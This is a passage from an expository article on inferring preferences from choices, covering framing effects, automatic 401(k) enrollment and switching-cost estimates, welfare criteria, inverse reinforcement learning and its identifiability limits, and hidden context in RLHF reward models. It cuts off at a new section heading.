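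The two labels together may have made A look second-rate. This would explain the missing buyers, but the theory rules it out by assuming that a product's value depends only on its own label. An economist who dropped this assumption could explain the figures but could no longer use them to test the theory.

Changing the labels can also show how many buyers don't respond to them. In a second example from Cheung and Masatlioglu, with only two products, A and B, A's share of sales is 60 percent with no labels, 70 percent when only A has one, 10 percent when only B has one, and 40 percent when both do. The 10 percent who buy A when only B has a label would buy A under any labels, and the 30 percent who buy B when only A has a label would always buy B. The other 60 percent respond to labels, but the figures don't show exactly how. For example, those who buy A unless only B has a label could be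 20 to 30 percent of all buyers.

The purchases don't show whether the label misleads anyone. A shopper may reasonably take "best-seller" as a sign of quality, in which case v(x) measures what they learned from the label. But v(x) could also measure a moment's distraction that led to the same purchases.

### Automatic enrollment

Defaults raise the same question with more money at stake. Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay into from their salary, often with a contribution from the employer. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company where employees had to sign up for the plan until April 1998. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3 percent of their salary into a money market fund unless they chose otherwise.

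Among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company, 37 percent of those hired shortly before the change took part in the plan, compared with 86 percent of those hired after it. The company also let employees join sooner than before, but Madrian and Shea found that this made almost no difference to participation.

The default also affected people who would have saved anyway. Of the participants hired after the change, 76 percent contributed exactly 3 percent of their salary, a rate that only about 10 percent of earlier participants had chosen. If automatic enrollment had only moved non-savers to 3 percent, about 53 percent of all new employees would have been at that rate, but 65 percent were. The extra 12 percent would probably have joined on their own at another rate. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of salary.

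Employees hired in different years might differ in other ways, but a randomized experiment found a similar effect. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Automatic enrollment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50 percent match on their savings.

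### How much would inertia have to be worth?

The simplest way to treat these choices as preferences is to add a bonus for the default. In Salant and Rubinstein's version, a person keeps the default if its utility plus the bonus is at least as high as every other option's utility. The bonus could stand for the trouble of filling in a form.

Enrollment figures can hardly refute the idea that the default option carries a bonus. A person who faces each default once can enroll both times, enroll neither time, follow the default both times, or go against it both times. A bonus that is never negative rules out only the last pattern. Economists have therefore asked how large the bonus must be to explain people's choices, and whether a bonus of that size is believable.

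Ben Handel estimated the cost of inertia in health insurance in a 2013 article, which he summarized in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). He compared two groups of about 1,500 employees who had joined the same firm a year apart and were almost identical demographically. When the premium for comprehensive insurance rose, the newest employees were much less likely to choose it than those who had joined a year earlier, many of whom already had it as their default. After accounting for health risks and attitudes to risk, Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* estimates the cost of inertia on California's public insurance exchange at 44 percent of the average premium.

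For pensions, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, used data from three companies that had changed their default contribution rates. In their basic model, an employee leaves the default d only if

Δ(d) ≥ γ,

where Δ(d) is the gain from moving to the contribution rate the employee likes best, and γ is the cost of opting out. To estimate both sides, they looked at two spikes in the data. Many employees contribute just enough to get the employer's full matching payment, and the size of that spike shows how strongly contributions respond to their price. This gives an estimate of what the contributions are worth to employees. The spike at the default then shows how much value people give up to avoid opting out.

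About 40 percent of employees acted as if opting out were free. For the rest, assuming a salary of $40,000, the estimated cost of opting out averaged more than $3,200, with a median above $2,200. Bernheim and colleagues found this hard to believe, since it implies that a typical employee would turn down thousands of dollars to avoid making a choice about the pension plan. The estimates are so high because many employees who would benefit greatly from saving stop contributing when the default falls from 3 percent to zero.

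### Does a switching cost explain anything?

The model with these costs reproduces the contribution rates well, including the spikes. Behavioral economists object that it fits the anomaly without explaining it. The only evidence for a cost of $3,200 is the inertia that the cost is supposed to explain, and if inertia had been twice as strong, the estimated cost would have been higher.

But several behavioral explanations have the same weakness. Bernheim and colleagues consider employees who put off the decision because they care too much about the present, employees who wrongly expect to deal with it soon, and employees who pay no attention. In all three cases the condition for leaving the default becomes

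Δ(d) ≥ D · γ,

where D is the extra weight that the situation gives to the cost of opting out. The data reveal only the product D · γ. A true cost of $30 with a weight of 100 therefore predicts exactly the same contributions as a true cost of $3,000 with a weight of 1. Calling the inertia procrastination makes the cost believable, but it transfers the difficulty to D. For present bias alone to produce a weight of 100, employees would have to value everything after today at one hundredth of its worth, a far more extreme bias than other studies find. If misplaced optimism is responsible, they must remain almost certain that they are about to change their contributions, even after failing to do so for months.

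Anchoring is easier to test. Under this explanation, the default changes what people want, perhaps because it seems like a recommendation. Anchoring and switching costs predict different contributions close to the default. Suppose the default is 3 percent. With a switching cost, someone whose ideal rate is 4 percent stays at 3, while someone whose ideal is 10 percent switches to 10, so few people choose rates just above or below the default. Anchoring instead pulls everyone's rate towards the default, which produces a spike without a gap on either side.

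When Bernheim and colleagues allowed for both, the model fitted slightly better and the estimated cost of opting out fell to $54 on average, with a median of $37. They consider anchoring the most plausible explanation. Madrian and Shea had also concluded that many employees take the default as investment advice. However, Blumenstock and colleagues ran further experiments in Afghanistan to separate the possible causes, and attributed the effect mostly to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans. Their evidence is more direct because they changed the conditions themselves, though the same causes may not explain the effect in an American firm.

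Economists who prefer the standard theory also have a reply in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025), which fits the behavior with a switching cost of about $250 in a model where people plan their saving over a lifetime. Choukhmane explains that employees who don't enroll now can make up for it by contributing more later. They lose less by waiting, so a lower switching cost is enough to explain why they wait.

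Choukhmane finds signs of this catching up in more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel. Automatic enrollment raised participation and contributions at 12 months, but much of the gain had disappeared by 36 months. The model also predicted behavior in 86 other 401(k) plans. This answers part of the objection, because a cost estimated in one place might not have predicted behavior elsewhere. The estimated cost of $250 is still high for the time it takes to fill in a form, but it is no longer absurd.

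Catching up later doesn't explain every case. In *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian studied employees who could withdraw money from their plan at any time without a penalty, so they could collect the employer's matching payment whatever they wanted to do with their own money. Half of them still contributed too little to get the full match, and gave up an average of 1.3 percent of their annual pay, which would be $520 a year on a salary of $40,000. Telling them exactly what they were missing did not raise their contributions.

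Similarly, most employees studied in *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) chose health plans that were financially worse than another available plan, whatever their likely medical bills. Those who passed up the better plan paid an average of $1,700 more a year. An economist can still call these choices preferences by adding a dislike of high deductibles or of thinking about money, but people would have to dislike these things enough to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars a year to avoid them.

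### Four verdicts on the same employees

Judging whether a default is good for people requires deciding which of their choices reveal what they want, and economists disagree about how to do this. Gul and Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that economics has no standard of what is better for people except what they would choose. Kőszegi and Rabin argued that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences, if economists add assumptions about what people want. Bernheim and Rangel proposed counting only rankings that hold in every frame, for example no matter which option is the default. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use the choices of people whose choices don't change with the frame.

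Madrian and Shea's figures show how the four approaches differ. If the employees hired before and after the change had the same preferences, and no one avoids an option because it is the default, then out of 100 employees, 37 would enroll under either default, 14 would stay out under either, and 49 would follow the default. For Kőszegi and Rabin's approach, we also assume that the employer matches contributions and allows free withdrawals, and that people prefer more money to less.

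| | 37 who always enroll | 49 who follow the default | 14 who never enroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gul and Pesendorfer | Prefer enrolling | Choose differently under each default, with no sign of a mistake | Prefer staying out |
| Kőszegi and Rabin | Choose correctly | Make a mistake when they stay out | Make a mistake |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Better off enrolled | No ranking | Better off outside |
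| Goldin and Reck | Prefer enrolling | Unknown, but the other two groups may be a guide | Prefer staying out |

Gul and Pesendorfer would let an economist describe the 49 with a switching cost, a taste for defaults or anything else that predicts their choices. To find out which default suits these employees better, the economist could let them choose between two employers that differ only in whether enrollment is automatic. This avoids guessing what people really want. But if a switching cost of $2,200 per person is a preference like any other, a rule that made every employee fill in a form would do serious harm.

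Under Kőszegi and Rabin's approach, even people who choose consistently can be wrong, as the 14 are here. That judgment depends on the assumption that people want more money. Choi, Laibson and Madrian's study supports the assumption by ruling out one obvious alternative, that employees needed their money for something else. People's own statements can also help. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* cites a 2001 survey at a large American employer, in which 68 percent of employees thought they were saving too little and 24 percent planned to save more soon, but only 3 percent did. Gul and Pesendorfer would not accept such statements as evidence about welfare.

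### Rankings that survive every frame

Bernheim and Rangel call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, in any frame. These rankings can't form a cycle. If tea were better than coffee, coffee better than juice and juice better than tea, the person couldn't pick any of them from a menu of all three. A policymaker who follows the rankings will therefore always find at least one option with no other ranked above it.

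However, the absence of a ranking does not mean indifference. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) gives the example of a traveler who picks Amsterdam over Brussels but has no strict preference between Korea and either city. If the traveler were indifferent between Korea and each city, Amsterdam and Brussels would have to be equally good. Likewise, the 49 employees may care a great deal about their pensions even though their choices don't rank the two options.

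Salant and Rubinstein point out a further difficulty. Suppose a shopper notices only the most prominent products and picks the best of them, and the frame determines how many she notices. The method then counts one product as unambiguously better than another only if she both likes it more and notices it sooner. Because the method treats liking and prominence identically, it can't rank an excellent product on the bottom shelf above a poor one at eye level.

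Bernheim and Rangel's remedy discards choices in which the person misunderstood the options. If researchers showed that the 49 didn't know how to join the plan, their choices to stay out would no longer count, and enrolling would be better for them. If researchers instead showed that the 49 wrongly took automatic enrollment as expert advice, their choices to stay in would no longer count, and staying out would be better for them. The method keeps its empirical content as long as the evidence of misunderstanding comes from something other than the disputed choices. An economist who discards choices because they look unwise is again judging preferences directly.

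### Learning from people who ignore the default

Goldin and Reck's approach can estimate what the whole group prefers, but it needs an assumption about how the preferences of people who follow the default relate to those of people who don't. Of the 51 employees who choose consistently, 37 (73 percent) enroll. If the other 49 have similar preferences, then 73 percent of all employees would rather be in the plan. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 37 percent, if all 49 would rather stay out, to 86 percent, if all 49 would rather enroll.

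Goldin and Reck stress that this step depends on how people's preferences are related to their sensitivity to the frame. Madrian and Shea's data suggest that the two are closely related. In the pay group with the lowest participation, automatic enrollment raised it from 13 to 80 percent, and in the group with the highest, from 68 to 95 percent. The same calculation then gives very different results:

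| | Follow the default | Consistent choosers who prefer enrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Pay group with the lowest participation | 67% | 13 / (13 + 20) = 39% |
| Pay group with the highest participation | 27% | 68 / (68 + 5) = 93% |

The default affects low-paid employees most, and the low-paid employees who ignore it mostly don't enroll. The overall figure of 73 percent therefore probably overstates how many of the employees who follow the default want to enroll. An economist could estimate this share separately for each pay group and combine the results, but employees who earn the same can still differ in other ways.

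*Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* found a similar link with income at an employer that matched only contributions above 12 percent, so staying at the default was probably a poor choice. Employees who stayed at the default earned about a third less than the pattern among other employees would predict. Low-paid employees may find active decisions harder. If so, the people who ignore a default are a poor guide to those who follow it.

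### How much harm a mistake does

A frame can change many people's choices without making any of them much worse off. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes this point about Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, in which the wording changed whether people preferred the certain program or the risky one. Both programs save 200 people on average, so the wording does no harm to someone who cares only about the average. Employees who follow a default may also be nearly indifferent, but this is implausible for those who lose $1,700 a year.

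Bernheim and colleagues estimated the harm from different defaults by applying Bernheim and Rangel's method to each explanation of inertia. If the cause is procrastination or inattention, the best default is largely the same across frames, even though the estimated burden of opting out differs. With procrastination, for example, the employees who opt out are mostly those who find it easy, so the weight given to that burden hardly matters. The best default is then usually the highest contribution that the employer matches. If the match is generous, setting the default at zero instead can cost employees 2 percent of their earnings or more.

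If the cause is anchoring, counting the choices made under every frame leaves it largely unclear which default is best. Bernheim and colleagues therefore also judge the outcomes by what employees would choose without an anchor. By that standard, the default makes little difference to employees' welfare, and because higher contributions cost the employer and the government money, the best default for society is zero. Anchoring fits the contribution records only slightly better than a switching cost of thousands of dollars, but it reverses the recommendation. An employer choosing between the two policies would need evidence about why people stay at the default. For example, it could ask some new employees to pick a rate with no default.

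## Inferring a reward function from an agent's behavior

A program that helps employees with their pensions could copy what they already do, including their inertia, or it could work out what they want and help them get it. Machine-learning researchers call the second approach inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward, which is a number for each thing that can happen, and a program learns to collect as much of it as possible. IRL tries to infer the reward from behavior.

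Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to obtain rewards for artificial agents. They argued that a reward often describes behavior much more briefly than a list of actions does. It can also guide an agent in places where nobody has recorded any actions. Engineers have inferred rewards from human driving and used them to steer self-driving cars in unfamiliar surroundings.

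The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies an action for every state. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

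The pension plan is an example with two states, enrolled and not enrolled. Each year an employee can keep their current status or switch, so there are four possible policies. An employee who always follows the default keeps the current status in both states.

### A reward that fits any policy

Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no behavior can rule out a constant reward, because all policies are optimal when every action earns the same reward. Afriat's theorem excludes the corresponding constant utility by assuming that more is better.

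Banning constant rewards doesn't help much. Any policy is optimal if the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes in each state and 0 for doing anything else, because the policy then earns the maximum at every step. For the employee, the reward would be 1 for keeping and 0 for switching. Each state works like a context cell with only one choice in it, so no choices can conflict.

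Most IRL methods allow for noise by assuming only that people take better actions more often. In the standard theory, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this theory still fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the employee keeps the current status 90 percent of the time, for example, rewards of ln 0.9 for keeping it and ln 0.1 for switching reproduce this behavior exactly. The exponentials of these rewards, 0.9 and 0.1, add up to 1 in both states, so both states have the same future value and only the immediate rewards affect the choice.

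### Separating wants from mistakes

These methods assume that people pursue their rewards well, apart from noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the person's rationality as a second unknown. They define a planner as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's good sense, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with a policy π if

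p(R) = π.

Even if an observer already knows what a person would do in every state, so that further watching can't help, every reward is compatible with every policy π. The proof uses a planner, meaning a function from rewards to policies, that ignores the reward and always produces π.

Here are five explanations of the employee who never switches:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Always keeps the current status |
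| 1 for keeping, 0 for switching | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for keeping, 0 for switching | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 1 for each year enrolled | Seeks reward, but never gets around to switching |
| −1 for each year enrolled | Avoids reward, but never gets around to switching |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate, and an observer can construct such pairs for any policy. Kőszegi and Rabin's approach would give the fourth pair as its explanation if enrolling were clearly the better deal. The fifth reverses both the reward and the planner of the fourth, which leaves the behavior unchanged.

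A program that acts on the wrong reward can do a lot of damage, measured by its regret, which is the difference between the best total reward it could have achieved and what it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: for any policy the program follows, there is a possible reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose one status is worth 1 to the employee and the other −1, and the program doesn't know which is which. If it enrolls the employee, its regret may be 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 either way, so its regret is 1, half the largest possible.

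### Does simplicity pick out the right explanation?

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Applying the planner to the reward in the simplest compatible pair gives the policy, and a little more code turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, such as the one that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. So no degenerate pair is much more complex than the simplest pair. Negating both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so a person's reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

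How much code this takes depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is written as the single symbol 0 and all other pairs take pages of code. Switching languages changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which short programs can express basic operations, such as finding a maximum or negating a function. Standard programming languages meet this condition, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

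They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias must specify how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The first two degenerate pairs need no such detail, because they imply that nobody ever makes a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in Allais's gambles. Their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

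Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs, since a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude them, but would still allow a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

The conjecture is the weaker part of the argument. Human behavior is complicated, and so is any reasonable account of it. If brains produce the behavior by combining wants with flawed planning, the reasonable pair may be the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each has to contain the policy. A similar argument would seem to make simplicity useless for choosing between theories in physics. A "law" that lists everything that ever happens needs no initial conditions,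 and is hardly longer than the shortest theory that generates the list.

But even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, its opposite remains a problem. A standard preference for simplicity halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of code. If reversing the planner and the reward took five bits, the odds against the opposite reward would be 32 to 1. Observing more behavior would not improve those odds, because both pairs predict the same behavior. A physicist who only wants predictions could use either pair, but a program that acts for the employee has to choose which of the two opposite rewards to pursue.

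Evidence from inside the agent might help us infer its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand that Bob can beat only if he holds four tens. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the tens. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether it calls when it expects to win or to lose. But we would have to trust that a variable labeled "probability of winning" represents that probability.

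Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that the observer can't get these assumptions from behavior alone. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Many researchers assume that the planner has a known form with a few unknown parameters. In 2015 and 2016, Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving the present too much weight. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds limited attention to the planner. A theory restricted in this way can fail to fit the behavior, because it excludes most of the planners that could otherwise explain it.

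*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that this kind of modeling can improve the inferred reward, but that the methods it reviews assume a fixed policy. The paper instead studies agents that are still learning. For example, an employee who switches pension plans after a year may have wanted the same things all along and only learned how the plans work.

The assumed planner may also be slightly wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who acts in every environment as if pursuing a reward close to the true one. The inferred reward then works about as well in new environments as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. This result covers an observer who misjudges how random the expert's choices are, because that mistake only changes the scale of the reward. It doesn't cover an employee who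 badly wants to be enrolled but never signs up, if no reward close to the true one would produce that behavior.

The observer may also not know whether the agent has mistaken beliefs. The employee may stay out of the plan because they think they're already enrolled. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers observers who don't know how an agent thinks the world works. It looks for the range of actions the agent might still take, given everything the observer has seen, instead of assuming one set of beliefs.

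### Adding history to the state

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another, in an environment with two states and two actions, is to take a different action in each state.

Two meals a day show why the second task fails. Suppose someone has soup or salad at lunch and again at dinner, and wants to avoid having the same thing twice. Let soup and salad be worth a and b at lunch, and c and d at dinner. The daily totals are:

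| Lunch | Dinner | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | Salad | a + d |
| Salad | Soup | b + c |
| Soup | Soup | a + c |
| Salad | Salad | b + d |

The first two totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the last two. So the two varied days can't both be better than both repetitive ones, whatever the four numbers are.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. A task that allows only one policy can also lack a suitable reward, but only if it prescribes an action in a state that the agent never reaches, where the action can't affect the total reward. Someone who always has soup for lunch and salad for dinner therefore still fits a Markov reward of 1 for each of those choices, so a single policy can't show that someone wants variety.

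Splitting a state removes the limit. If "dinner after soup" and "dinner after salad" are separate states, a reward of 1 for any dinner that differs from lunch makes both varied policies optimal and no others. The Maurice example splits "home" in the same way, but by what he turned down rather than by what happened earlier.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, let the reward depend on everything that has happened so far. They examine the hypothesis that all goals amount to maximizing a sum of rewards. If someone's preferences over histories satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, each history h has a utility u(h). The reward for an event t that follows h can then be

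r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility gained over the whole history, so the hypothesis is trivially true. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent would generally need to remember the entire past to calculate such a reward.

They restore Markov rewards with a fifth axiom. Suppose A and B are two possible continuations, and the same event t happens before either one. The axiom requires that

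u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. A shared beginning can weaken a preference about what comes next but can't reverse it. The diner who wants variety violates this, preferring salad after soup and soup after salad. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a Markov reward, with discounting that may depend on the event, exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

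Some attitudes to risk also violate the axiom. Suppose a gambler receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the gambler dislikes variation strongly enough, they choose the opposite of what they received, so that the total is always 1. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which Markov rewards can express this and other kinds of tasks.

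According to one argument about advanced AI, a capable agent that nobody can exploit must act as if it maximizes expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah, in 2018, and Richard Ngo, in 2019, criticized this argument by considering utility functions over whole histories. Shah argued that any behavior maximizes some such function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it always twitches and 0 to all others. Ngo likewise argued that coherence is a trivial requirement for preferences over whole histories. A complete history never repeats, so each choice is again the only one in its context cell.

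Katja Grace replied in 2021 that the argument still describes a pressure on agents to become more consistent. If an agent already cares about certain outcomes and its inconsistency prevents some of them, it has a reason to change. This reply assumes that the agent cares about outcomes, but the twitching robot need not care about any.

Another possible reply is that a utility function explains behavior only if it describes the behavior more simply than a list of actions would. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give the example of the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. By contrast, "it wants to twitch" is no shorter than "it twitches". On this view, Shah's conclusion about unrestricted utility still stands,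 but it doesn't imply that all goals explain behavior equally well.

### Keeping the reward fixed while the environment changes

One way to make an inferred reward testable is to let it depend only on outcomes. In the pension example, the reward would then depend on whether the employee ends up enrolled, which rules out a reward for keeping the current status. A rational employee who prefers being enrolled stays enrolled or, if not yet enrolled, enrolls. One who prefers not being enrolled does the opposite. The other two policies, always keeping the current status and always switching, are optimal only for an employee who is exactly indifferent. So an employee who always keeps the default is either indifferent or not planning rationally for a reward that depends only on outcomes.

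Amin and Singh also use rewards on states, and require the reward to stay the same while the environment changes. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that it sometimes passes on the way. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11 steps away, it must value y too.

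An experimenter who could redesign the environment completely would need few experiments. The first ones let the agent choose between pairs of states, which identifies the best and worst states as in a knockout tournament. For every other state, the experimenter then lets the agent either stay there for certain or take a gamble between the worst state and the best, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Because one experiment can test many states at once, about 20 experiments are enough to find the rewards of 100 states to within one hundredth of the range between the worst and best rewards. The scale and starting point of the rewards remain arbitrary, and the experiments can't rule out a constant reward.

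Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried many methods that used a single maze, and even the best had an error above 5 on at least one square. With an error that large, the experimenter can't tell which of the smaller rewards are real.

Requiring one reward for all environments is a real restriction. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. If the observer may choose a new reward for each environment, the environment is just another context variable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough from one another, an inferred reward can work in new ones even when the observer hasn't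 identified it completely. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to infer rewards that will carry over to new tasks.

If the planner is unknown, however, observing the agent in new environments isn't enough to identify its reward, since a planner that ignores the reward can produce any behavior in all of them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's approach: the agent acts optimally and adapts perfectly to new environments, the observer can design those environments, and nothing relevant is hidden. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

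### Comparing a goal with a rival explanation

Orseau and colleagues compare the hypothesis that something has a goal with the hypothesis that it is a "device", which reacts to its surroundings by fixed rules. They give each hypothesis a probability of one half, then update these probabilities based on the behavior. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with four balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons, though it sometimes makes a wrong move. A device responds only to what is in front of it and to its own last move.

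The middle columns below give the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction. The last column is derived from them.

| Behavior | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | under 0.01% |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | over 99.9% |
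| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |
| Changes its target, one goal allowed | 64.5 | 92.1 | under 0.01% |
| Changes its target, several goals allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 | over 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same path. The triangle heads for one balloon, then turns away and goes to another. If the triangle can have only one goal, a device explains the path better than an agent does. Orseau and colleagues also let the goal change along the way, which makes the current goal a hidden context variable. But each change lowers the probability of the explanation, so a new goal has to predict enough moves to make up for it. Liang's penalty on extra preference orders has the same effect. Without such a penalty, one could explain every step by adding a new goal.

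The result depends on which hypotheses the observer compares. For the random path, the hypothesis that the agent picks each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, better than either of the two considered. The 92 percent probability of a device means only that the device hypothesis explains the path better than the other one, though both explain it poorly.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, therefore use random choice as the rival. They consider agents that pursue a given goal with every degree of competence, and measure how much better the best-fitting one predicts the behavior than random guessing does. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is

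0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing has a log probability of −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions.

Suppose the default-following employee makes a single decision and is equally likely to start out enrolled or not enrolled. If someone who wants to be enrolled keeps that status with probability q, they would keep the other status with probability 1 − q. The employee always keeps their current status, so the best prediction under this goal is q = 1/2, which is random guessing, and the goal scores 0. The goal of keeping whatever status one has scores 0.69. The measure can therefore rule out a particular goal. But if the observer may search through all possible rewards, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because one of those rewards gives 1 for whatever the agent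 does. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to unknown goals by searching a specified class of utility functions, and the result means little unless that class excludes most utility functions.

The measure also gives the same score to a mouse that always avoids the cheese and a mouse that always reaches it. Like simplicity, it can't distinguish an agent that pursues a reward from one that pursues the opposite reward badly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving agents that do worse than chance a negative score would separate the two, but this assumes that consistently bad results come from an opposite goal rather than consistently bad planning.

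*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective, partly because goals can be described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probabilities depend on the observer's prior knowledge, and call their definition of agency relative. An observer can still test some descriptions of a goal against each other by changing the environment. If the observer replaces the cheese with bread and the mouse runs to it just as fast, the mouse wasn't after cheese alone.

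## Language models: hidden context in training data and in tests of their choices

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these marks to fit a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model is a single utility function inferred from many people's choices.

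### One score per answer

The standard formula, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, gives answer a the score u(a) and says that an annotator prefers a to b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

The odds of preferring a to b are then e^(u(a) − u(b)), so the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for each pair. The odds of A over C must be 2.25 to 1, which means about 69 percent prefer A to C. The formula allows annotators to disagree, but only as noise around a single ranking.

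In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) attribute much of the disagreement among annotators to hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or the day of the week. Utility is u(a, z) in their model, where z is the hidden context. Apart from ties, the share of annotators who prefer a to b is the share of contexts in which u(a, z) is higher than u(b, z).

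Suppose a third of annotators care most about accuracy, a third about brevity and a third about warmth, and they rank three answers as follows:

| Main concern | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| Brevity | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| Warmth | C ≻ A ≻ B |

Two thirds of the annotators prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle even though each annotator's preferences are consistent, so no single score per answer can reproduce them.

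### What hidden types can't explain

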